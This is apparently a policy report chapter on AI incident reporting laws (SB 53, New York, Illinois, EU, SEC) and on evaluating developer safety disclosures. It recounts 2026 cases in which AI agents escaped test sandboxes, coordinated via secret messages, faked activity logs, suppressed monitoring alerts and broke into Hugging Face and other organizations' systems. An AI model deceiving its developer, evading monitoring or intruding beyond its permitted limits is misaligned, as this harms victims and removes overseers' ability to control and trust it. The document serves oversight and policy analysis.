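The people in the bottom row had no say in the release of the model and probably never saw an estimate of its risk. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to carry insurance or set money aside for them. In contrast, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a larger accident among themselves, up to a limit. A similar pool for AI developers would need a rule for dividing the cost. The fairest rule would charge each company according to the risk its models add, but developers don't yet publish that figure.

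## Deciding which incidents to report, to whom and when

A developer's risk estimates are guesses until something goes wrong, and outsiders often depend on the developer to tell them about an incident. California requires developers to report certain incidents to the state. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026, a state official said the event fell below the reporting threshold. Whether he was right depends on the definition of a reportable incident, which is less than a hundred words long.

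### The four kinds of incident in California

In SB 53, the California Legislature defines a *critical safety incident* as any of four things:

- *Compromised weights.* Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and the result is death or bodily injury.
- *Catastrophe.* A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- *Loss of control.* Someone dies or suffers bodily injury because a frontier model is no longer under control.
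- *Deception.* A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied the weights of a model that can break into hospitals, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft as compromised weights until somebody got hurt, and by then the thieves might have sold copies. A single injury is enough to make compromised weights or loss of control reportable. The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion matter only for the other two kinds of incident, which refer to catastrophic risk.

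The developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The 24-hour rule is flawed because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Suppose a model has escaped its developer's control and is about to switch off the ventilators in a hospital. This is not yet a loss-of-control incident under the act, because nobody has been injured. Any sensible company would call the police at this point, but unless the model also deceived its developer, the duty to warn them within 24 hours seems to begin only when the first patient is injured.

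A report need only include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports, so a company that an AI model has attacked could file one. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

### Triggers and deadlines compared

New York and Illinois use nearly the same four kinds of incident as California. New York's deadline is shorter than California's, and Illinois appears to have the same deadline as New York. The EU's code of practice sets a different deadline for each type of harm.

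| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Compromised weights or loss of control, if someone is hurt; catastrophe; deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, an appropriate authority |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nearly the same | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
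| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Nearly the same | Apparently 72 hours | State emergency management agency |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days from learning that the model was involved | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and copying of weights | 5 days | Same |
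| | Death | 10 days | Same |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same |
| SEC, Form 8-K | Cybersecurity incident affecting a listed company's own systems, if material to investors | 4 business days from deciding that it is material | The public |

Signatories of the EU code must also update their report at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that. SB 53 lets developers amend their reports when they learn more but doesn't require them to. This is a weakness, because a company usually files its first report when it knows least about the incident.

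Even a well-established regulator can struggle to define an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, gives the example of the federal law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. Congress passed the law in 2022, but four years later the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition.

### Harm, behavior and near misses

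A law can require a report when harm nearly happened, when a model has behaved dangerously, or when it has caused harm. Suppose an agent tries to leave its *sandbox*, the isolated environment where the developer tests it. If a firewall stops the agent, that is a near miss. If the agent gets out and does nothing further, it has behaved dangerously without causing harm. If it then disables a hospital's computers and patients die, it has caused harm.

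Harm is the easiest trigger to apply because people can usually agree that someone has died. But a regulator that relies on it learns very little from the failures that come before any harm. If 1 escape in 200 injures somebody, there is a 61 percent chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) that the first 100 escapes injure nobody, in which case the regulator would not hear about any of them.

American aviation learned from a crash that airlines need to share warnings about near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

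The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes, and operators must still notify investigators of accidents immediately. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

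Developers could use a similar system, but removing names would protect them less. Thousands of pilots fly into Dulles, so a report without a name usually doesn't identify the pilot. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and an official who read that "several hundred agents attacked a website that hosts AI models" would know which company was involved.

American banking rules set a reporting threshold between actual harm and merely possible harm. Banks must notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer incident has seriously disrupted their business or is "reasonably likely" to do so. The regulators' first draft used "could", but they changed it because nearly any computer fault could disrupt a bank.

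### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and it relied on a sandbox to contain them. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models escaped and reasoned that Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their test.

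| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity |
| July 9–13 | Two models take about 17,600 hacking actions on the internet and enter Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion itself, announces the breach |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |
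| Early August | OpenAI staff tell a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards |
| August 10 | A California official says the event did not meet the reporting threshold |
| Late August | Outside investigators report that about 1,200 agents found a message board and about 700 joined the attack |

The action count comes from a Politico report quoted in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August 10 hearing. OpenAI's technical report dates its own finding to July 20. Fortune (2026) covered the conference. The local news site Mission Local reported the irregular activity in May and the investigators' findings.

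OpenAI told the public within about a day of identifying its agents, although state law didn't require it to. But the victim had found the attack first, and important facts about its scale came out more than a month later.

### Testing California's answer

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement identifies which part of the definition the attack failed to meet.

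Compromised model weights are the easiest kind of incident to rule out. Nobody has reported that the agents copied or altered weights, or that anyone was injured.

It can't have been a loss-of-control incident either, even though OpenAI did lose control. The act's definition requires death or bodily injury, and the theft of a password caused neither.

There also seems to have been no catastrophe. The act lists autonomous cyberattacks as one way a catastrophe could happen, but nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion. A lawyer might argue that *any* harm counts, however small, once a risk of this type materializes. That reading strains the word "materialization", since the risk is defined as one of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

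The state's answer is much less secure on deception, which has four conditions.

The agents appear to have deceived OpenAI. According to the investigators, they left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, and faking a log is a deceptive technique on any ordinary reading of the term.

*Did they do it to subvert controls or monitoring?* The sandbox was a control and the logs were a form of monitoring. The question under the act is what the deception was meant to subvert, so the agents' further motive shouldn't matter, even if OpenAI were to argue that they only wanted a better test score.

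*Did it happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior?* The law's exclusion covers tests designed to elicit *deception of the developer*, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. KQED therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI could reply that a model told to hack, with its filters off, might be expected to attack its own enclosure. That argument is fairly good for the escape but weaker for the faked logs.

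The hardest condition is whether the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, partly because the act doesn't say what the increase is measured from. Learning that hundreds of agents will coordinate an attack on a real company without anyone asking them to should raise almost anyone's estimate of the risk. The state could point out that OpenAI already treated its models as highly capable at hacking, so a successful hack was no surprise, but knowing that a model can break into networks is different from knowing that agents will coordinate an attack unprompted.

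The argument that the incident counts as reportable deception is therefore stronger than the state's short answer suggests, though a court could still reject it on the last condition. Snow spoke roughly two weeks before the investigators published their findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. The California Assembly's paper for the same hearing describes the duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, which omits deception.

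OpenAI may have had to tell the state about the attack even if it wasn't a critical safety incident. Omitting it from the company's next confidential summary of risks from internal use would be odd, though these summaries are normally due only once a quarter.

### The same facts under other rules

Apart from the state's own answer, everything in this table is inference. The dates assume that the clock started on July 20.

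| Regime | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| California, as the state reads SB 53 | No | None |
| California, if the attack counts as deception | Yes | August 4 |
| New York or Illinois, if their laws had been in force | The same dispute over deception | July 23, on a 72-hour deadline |
| EU code of practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | July 25 |
| SEC, if OpenAI had been a listed company | Only if the attack was material to investors | July 24, if it decided that on July 20 |

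The AI Act mainly regulates models on the market, so the EU answer is firmer for the model already on sale than for the unreleased one. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED didn't identify them when it reported that statement.

The SEC's rule could apply because the agents had first moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's own research network. If OpenAI had been a listed company, its lawyers would have had to consider whether that movement alone was a material incident.

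State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, the earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. He is probably right, because SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, or if important controls failed, provided that the event demonstrably raised the risk of severe harm. People could still have argued about the risk, but not about deception or the purpose of the test. New York's original bill listed similar incidents.

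### When the clock starts and who has to know

SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts on the day the developer "discovers" the incident. For the Hugging Face attack, that was probably July 20, when OpenAI linked it to its agents. But if the irregular activity in May was a reportable deception, a reporting period that started then would have ended by June 15, almost four weeks before the break-in. Outsiders can't tell which start date is right, because the investigators examined only June 26 to July 13 and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated the problem.

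An engineer who sees a strange log entry has not necessarily discovered an incident. If every anomaly started the reporting period, companies would have to report before they understood what had happened. But they could delay reporting by not consulting their legal department if the period began only when that department reached a conclusion. Under New York's first bill, the period also began when a developer knew enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The SEC's ban on unreasonable delay in judging materiality serves a similar purpose.

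In a second OpenAI case, the company's models gained access in June 2026 to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not learn of this until August, so a deadline counted from discovery would have started only then. It told the Australian government on September 10, between 10 and 40 days after the discovery. This report would have met a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI discovered the access on or after August 26, and would have missed a 72-hour deadline in either case. No American rule in the comparison above clearly set either deadline for this event, since nobody has reported an injury.

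The Medicare case also shows that a report to California may not reach the people who need it. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the victim of an attack. Officials may forward a report to certain bodies, but the act's list of them, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, doesn't include foreign governments or the owner of the hacked system, who is usually best able to change the passwords.

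Anthropic's case raises a different problem, which is that a company can't discover incidents it doesn't look for. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity evaluations and found that its models had entered the systems of three organizations. It disclosed this on July 30, nine days after the announcement. The incidents dated back to April, so under a rule that counts from discovery, the reporting period would not have begun for more than three months.

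If the deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, the developer has an incentive not to check its logs. A separate rule can correct this by requiring the developer to monitor for incidents and record what it checked and when. A regulator could then treat an incident as discovered on the day reasonable monitoring would have found it.

### Proposals to widen reporting

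On August 21, OpenAI proposed that SB 53 should require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

This would fix one gap, because OpenAI's definition clearly covers the Hugging Face attack, which happened before one of the models was on sale. The word "could" also brings in some near misses. But the quoted proposal is for developers to *monitor* for such conduct, with no deadline for reporting it and no named recipient for the report. The definition is also narrow. On July 20 OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a website for sharing code. An escape like that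 would probably fall outside the definition, because posting to a public website doesn't get past anybody else's security controls.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports mixed reactions to OpenAI's request. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed it because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. A Business Insider journalist suggested that OpenAI wanted to advertise how well its unreleased models hack and take credit for slowing them down. Hugging Face's chief executive had already called on August 3 for mandatory disclosure of attacks by agents. The gap OpenAI described is real, whatever its motive.

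In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also list triage, or how incident information is sorted, among the early choices that will affect how the state manages AI risk for years. Triage matters because SB 53 doesn't say which reports officials should read first.

Eight days later, Newsom released recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which four experts had advised. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the recommendations would expand incident reporting and let the state order a model shut down in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from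 15 days to 48 hours.

In the Hugging Face case, the shorter deadline alone would have achieved nothing. No deadline applies if the event wasn't a critical safety incident, and if it was, the 48 hours would have run from July 20 to July 22, a day after OpenAI disclosed it publicly. The wider definition matters more, and its wording will decide whether an escape that injures no one counts. A 48-hour deadline would make more difference in a case like Medicare, where the developer knew for at least ten days before it told the government.

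Saxena reported on November 26, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation to make the change and that Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass it before he left office. A definition written in 30 days could repeat SB 53's mistakes, particularly if the drafters don't first test it on the 2026 incidents.

### Too many reports or too few

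The usual objection to a wider trigger is that officials would get more trivial reports than they could read, which can easily happen. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitoring flags 1 in 1,000 of them. If it reported every flag, it would send 365,000 reports a year. Ten officials who each read eight reports a day, 230 days a year, would get through 18,400, about 5 percent of the total. A report of a serious escape could go unread for months, and the developer could still truthfully say that it had reported the escape.

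But this is mostly an argument against reporting raw flags. If the developer investigates first and 1 flag in 1,000 proves to be a real escape, the officials would receive 365 reports a year from that company and could read them all in about five working days. The developer would then decide which flags are real, so the state should occasionally inspect a random sample of the dismissed ones.

Under-reporting is harder to measure than over-reporting because nobody can count the reports that companies didn't make. KQED pointed out in July that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knew how often models had escaped at companies that didn't disclose it. Meta disclosed incidents only after OpenAI had. The state now refers to "dozens" of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

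Voluntary promises did little to fill the gap. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, looked for serious-incident reporting frameworks and found no information about one at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's safety framework said the company would "aim to share" information with governments if a model reached one of the framework's critical capability levels and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Because the model must first reach one of those levels, an escape by a less capable model wouldn't qualify.

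Companies that disclose incidents also expose themselves to accusations and lawsuits. The Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to OpenAI on August 3, accusing it of being unable or unwilling to make its products safe. In November, California's attorney general sued the company over cyberattacks by its agents. Both responses may be justified, but a competitor with an undisclosed incident will have noticed that they came after OpenAI identified itself.

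Aviation avoids this by protecting people who report promptly, though only for unintentional mistakes that didn't cause an accident. An AI version could waive the fine for a near miss that the developer reports within the deadline, which would give companies a reason to report. They would still be fully liable for harm to other people, including harm from an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

Officials currently hear little about incidents, so the reporting threshold should start low, even if that produces too many reports. They can raise it after a year if many reports prove trivial, but starting too high would leave them unaware of incidents they could have learned from. Reporting should be required whenever a model gets out of its test environment or enters someone else's system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. Blocked attempts are much more common, so a quarterly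 count with a few examples would probably be enough.

### Confidential or public reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records law, with good reason. A report may describe a weakness that the victim hasn't fixed yet. A company may also write more frankly to an official than to a journalist, especially if a lawsuit is likely.

Anthropic's review, however, is strong evidence for public disclosure. Anthropic searched its old evaluations because OpenAI had made its announcement publicly. If OpenAI had instead sent a confidential report to California officials, Anthropic might not have known to look, and three organizations might not have learned that an AI model had been in their systems. The warning from the United crew's near miss in 1974 similarly went unheeded because it stayed inside one company.

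The state's yearly public summary is a poor substitute. It can come up to a year after the event, and officials must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. It also covers only critical safety incidents. If the state keeps its current reading of that term, the first summary, due in 2027, could include none of the dozens of escapes the governor cites as his reason for changing the law.

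Different readers need the information at different times. The owner of a hacked system and any authority that can help contain the model need to know within hours. Other developers need to know within days what type of failure to look for, but not the exact flaw. The public can wait a few weeks for a fuller account, until the victim has made repairs. A law could set a separate deadline for each group, as the EU code already does for different kinds of harm. It could also require the developer to justify any delay in publication to the agency that holds the confidential report.

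## Judging whether a disclosure is accurate and useful

Outsiders usually can't repeat a developer's tests or read its logs, but they can learn a lot by reading its disclosures closely. Suppose a developer writes, "In 2026 we recorded three serious loss-of-control incidents and contained them all." A reader could check this claim in five steps.

1. *Find the definition and its version.* "Serious" could mean that somebody was injured, or only that a model left its test environment. Counts that use different definitions can't be compared. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A suit by four nonprofits against five developers, Irreplaceable Education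 Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), refers to reports of thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. The two figures cover different companies and events, so both could be right.
2. *Find the evidence for each claim.* The developer's monitoring probably produced the count of three. If it catches 60 percent of incidents, the true number is more likely to be about five. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that, according to Bonta, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Without a detection rate, a reader should treat three as a minimum.
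3. *Look for what is missing or redacted.* The developer's framework lists what it promised to publish, so a reader can tick off each item. A redaction should hide something that would help an attacker or a competitor. "The model broke into 31 of 40 test networks through a flaw in [redacted]" does this. "The model broke into [redacted] of 40 test networks" mostly hides how well the model did.
4. *Compare the claim with the last report and with other companies.* Three incidents look better than last year's nine. But if the developer ran 900,000 test sessions last year and 100,000 this year, the rate rose from 1 to 3 per 100,000.
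5. *Ask who could contradict it.* A company that an agent attacked has its own logs, while an escape that stays inside the developer's network may leave no outside witness. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that developers disclosed some escapes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

### The steps applied to a system card

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 gives mixed results:

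| Step | What Anthropic reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The model is "near the border" of CB-2, the threshold for replacing a leading specialist | Fails, because the threshold doesn't specify in how many areas the model must replace one |
| Evidence | In 41 of 886 ordinary uses, the model stated an unverified guess as fact | Passes, because readers get both the count and the total |
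| Omissions | Internal measures of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research inform its verdict | Fails, because Anthropic didn't publish them |
| Comparison with earlier models | The model scored lower than two predecessors on a virology task, probably because its answers were shorter | Passes, because Anthropic reports an awkward result and explains it |
| Comparison with other companies | The risk of a government obtaining the model's biological capabilities is no higher than for models already on the market | Fails, because this could stay true while every model became more dangerous |
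| Contradiction | Many tests used a version of the model without the usual training to refuse | Fails, because the public version refuses and has biology filters, so its users can't repeat those tests |

A statement can fail here and still be true. The two passages that pass report measurements, while two of the four that fail state conclusions. A reader can rely on the card's account of the tests but should treat its conclusions as the opinion of a company that wants to sell the model.

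The third step has already led to a public accusation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's own framework and claimed that the company had broken SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). The dispute was over extra safeguards, which OpenAI said apply only to models with enough autonomy. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said it didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the new model lacked that autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already scored highest in the world on tests of autonomous work. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

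The accusation relied only on public documents, which is an argument for requiring companies to publish their frameworks. But OpenAI could defend itself because a sentence it had written was unclear.

### Grades for twelve frameworks

Vague promises are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion is scored from 0 to 100 percent. A framework gets 0 percent if it doesn't mention the criterion, 25 percent if it addresses it partially, and 50 percent if it addresses it moderately. A commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may consider".

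The criteria carry different weights, but they fall into four groups that each count for a quarter of the total. Anthropic had the highest total, (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4, or about 34 percent. OpenAI got 33 percent, the median was 18 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8 percent.

| Group of criteria | Median | Highest company | Score if one company copied the best practice on every criterion |
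|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks, for example with safeguards | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Total | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows that a company could reach 75 percent on governance by copying its peers' best practices. Good practices therefore exist, but most companies haven't adopted them. For risk analysis, combining the best practices would reach only 39 percent, which suggests that nobody has good methods yet.

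Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent. Seven companies scored zero on internal audits. None promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

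These percentages measure what a company's documents say, not how safe the company is. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework promised to share test results. A careful company may also score low because it publishes little. Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a capability threshold earns credit even if it is too high to flag any dangerous capability.

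Their rankings depend on judgment too. They gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch, another grader, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. They disclose that SaferAI, where they worked, helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Three of them also co-wrote the earlier paper that supplied the criteria. They publish the reasons and quotations behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether these ties affected the grades.

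Two companies revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025 xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but by August it wrote only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research. In the next version of its framework, it referred only to "historical rates" and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Each change made it harder for outsiders to show that the company had broken a promise.

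Some of the grades are now out of date. Anthropic's 34 percent is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. The new version dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally, though Anthropic explained the change at length. Google DeepMind revised its framework again in April 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its own in September. The study is still useful for its method and for the weaknesses the companies share, but any framework that has changed needs to be regraded.

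### Penalties for false statements and broken promises

SB 53 allows civil penalties against a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the penalty depends on the severity of the violation and that only the Attorney General can sue. The maximum of $1 million per violation is about two hours' revenue for a developer with revenue of $4 billion a year. The total could be higher if a court counted many violations, but Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework.

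Other laws allow much larger penalties against the same company:

| Rule | Maximum penalty | For a developer with $4 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $120 million |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation in a suit by the state | $2.5 billion, if a court counted one violation for each of a million misled customers |
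| White House accord | None | Nothing |

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer for giving it incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can therefore check whether a developer's report is accurate, while a Californian who reads one usually has to trust the developer.

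The White House accord has no such force. Leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". A company that broke the accord would face no penalty under it. But if the company falsely told customers that it followed the accord, a state could treat this as an ordinary deceptive business practice.

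### Enforcement so far

No developer is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53. Bonta's November 16, 2026, suit against OpenAI, the first by a state over attacks by AI agents, relies on other laws. The complaint's cover cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. He also alleges that OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has yet decided who is right.

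The state probably chose consumer law because of what SB 53 leaves out. SB 53 bans misleading statements only about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and compliance with the framework, and a state official had already said the attack wasn't reportable. Under consumer law, Bonta can challenge any misleading assurance about safety. He is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them, which could cost it far more than a few SB 53 penalties.

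The nonprofits' suit uses the same consumer law, partly because private groups can't sue under SB 53. Since voters changed the Unfair Competition Law in 2004, private plaintiffs have also had to show that they lost money or property. An organization that is only worried about a future catastrophe may not qualify.

Federal action is at an earlier stage. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories the first official American enforcement action on rogue agents, but the agency hasn't accused any of them of breaking the law.

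### Employees and auditors

Employees are often the only people who know that a published statement is wrong. SB 53 protects people who report a danger to the public or a breach of the act, but the protection extends mainly to staff who work on risk. An engineer who tests models for hacking skills would probably qualify, but a salesperson who discovers that nobody is checking customers' identities probably wouldn't. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people covered.

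According to Regulatory Oversight (2025), a court can grant only an injunction and lawyers' fees under this act. An engineer fired for reporting a false risk summary might get the job back, but apparently not lost pay. California's general whistleblower law may offer more, since it protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of any law.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, with an unredacted report available to the Attorney General on request. The state still doesn't require yearly audits, but in September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on who may carry out audits. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028.

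Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 requires auditors who check AI systems' compliance with state law to register with the state from January 2029. An auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work or have an interest likely to impair its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked at the developer and was materially responsible there for the subject of the audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary status for state-approved verifiers. An executive order later brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

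Even a fully independent auditor needs a standard to check a company against. If a framework promises only to "consider" pausing work on a dangerous model, the auditor can confirm only that managers discussed a pause. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic limited its roughly yearly outside reviews to whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. Random Lengths News reports that the recommendations Newsom released in November would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Auditors could then check companies against the state's standards as well as their own promises.

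### Why companies hold back

Suppose two developers each had 50 escapes last year. One reports all 50, while the other uses a narrow definition and reports 5. Newspapers, customers and prosecutors will probably treat the first company as more dangerous. After OpenAI told the state about its 80 losses of control, Bonta put the figure in his press statement. A competitor's lawyers could conclude that it is safer not to count. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with redacted messages and public blog posts, so the case doesn't clearly show a company getting in trouble for being too open.

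One remedy is a *safe harbor*, which protects a company from some liability if it meets certain conditions. SB 53 has a small one for statements made in good faith, and according to Mondaq, an audit can help reduce a developer's liability under one of the new California laws. Victims may receive less compensation as a result. Companies would also have a reason to choose the most lenient auditor, unless the state removed auditors who missed obvious problems.

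Evidence from securities law suggests that safe harbors can improve what companies write. In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that came with meaningful warnings. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) studied the risk factors that companies published under this rule, first voluntarily and later because the SEC required it. While disclosure was voluntary, companies that were more likely to be sued listed more risks, updated the wording more often and wrote more readably. After it became mandatory, the other companies improved and narrowed the gap. This suggests that the threat of lawsuits doesn't always lead to boilerplate, at least when specific warnings give companies legal protection.

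Some information is dangerous or commercially valuable. A description of the prompts that got past a safeguard would help attackers until the developer fixed the safeguard, and competitors could use details of training. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose their training data, and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

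Confidential filing deals with this by giving officials the full text and the public a summary. But then only a few officials can check the disclosure, and they may lack the time or skill. Bonta's complaint shows that a company may withhold the full text even from investigators. A developer could at least let an independent reader compare the public and confidential versions and state whether the redactions change the conclusion. This would take little effort, and the reader wouldn't have to reveal any secrets.

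Outside evaluators can close some of the gap between what a company knows and what its readers know. They need access to the most dangerous version of a model, and every extra person with access makes theft or a leak more likely. They also need to publish what they find, but none of the twelve frameworks guaranteed publication. Few experts can do this work. One writer of the Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi and colleagues has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser now works at OpenAI. The study discloses these moves, and they don't show that anyone was biased. But a rule barring everyone with ties to a developer would exclude many of the qualified people.

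### Whether mandatory disclosure changes behavior

The closest evidence from finance comes from American mines. Since 2010, mine owners that report to the SEC have had to include their safety violations in their financial reports, although the government was already publishing the same records online. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners don't report to the SEC. Citations and injuries fell by roughly a tenth more at the mines under the new rule, and labor productivity fell slightly. The information was already public, so the likely reason is that investors and managers paid more attention to it.

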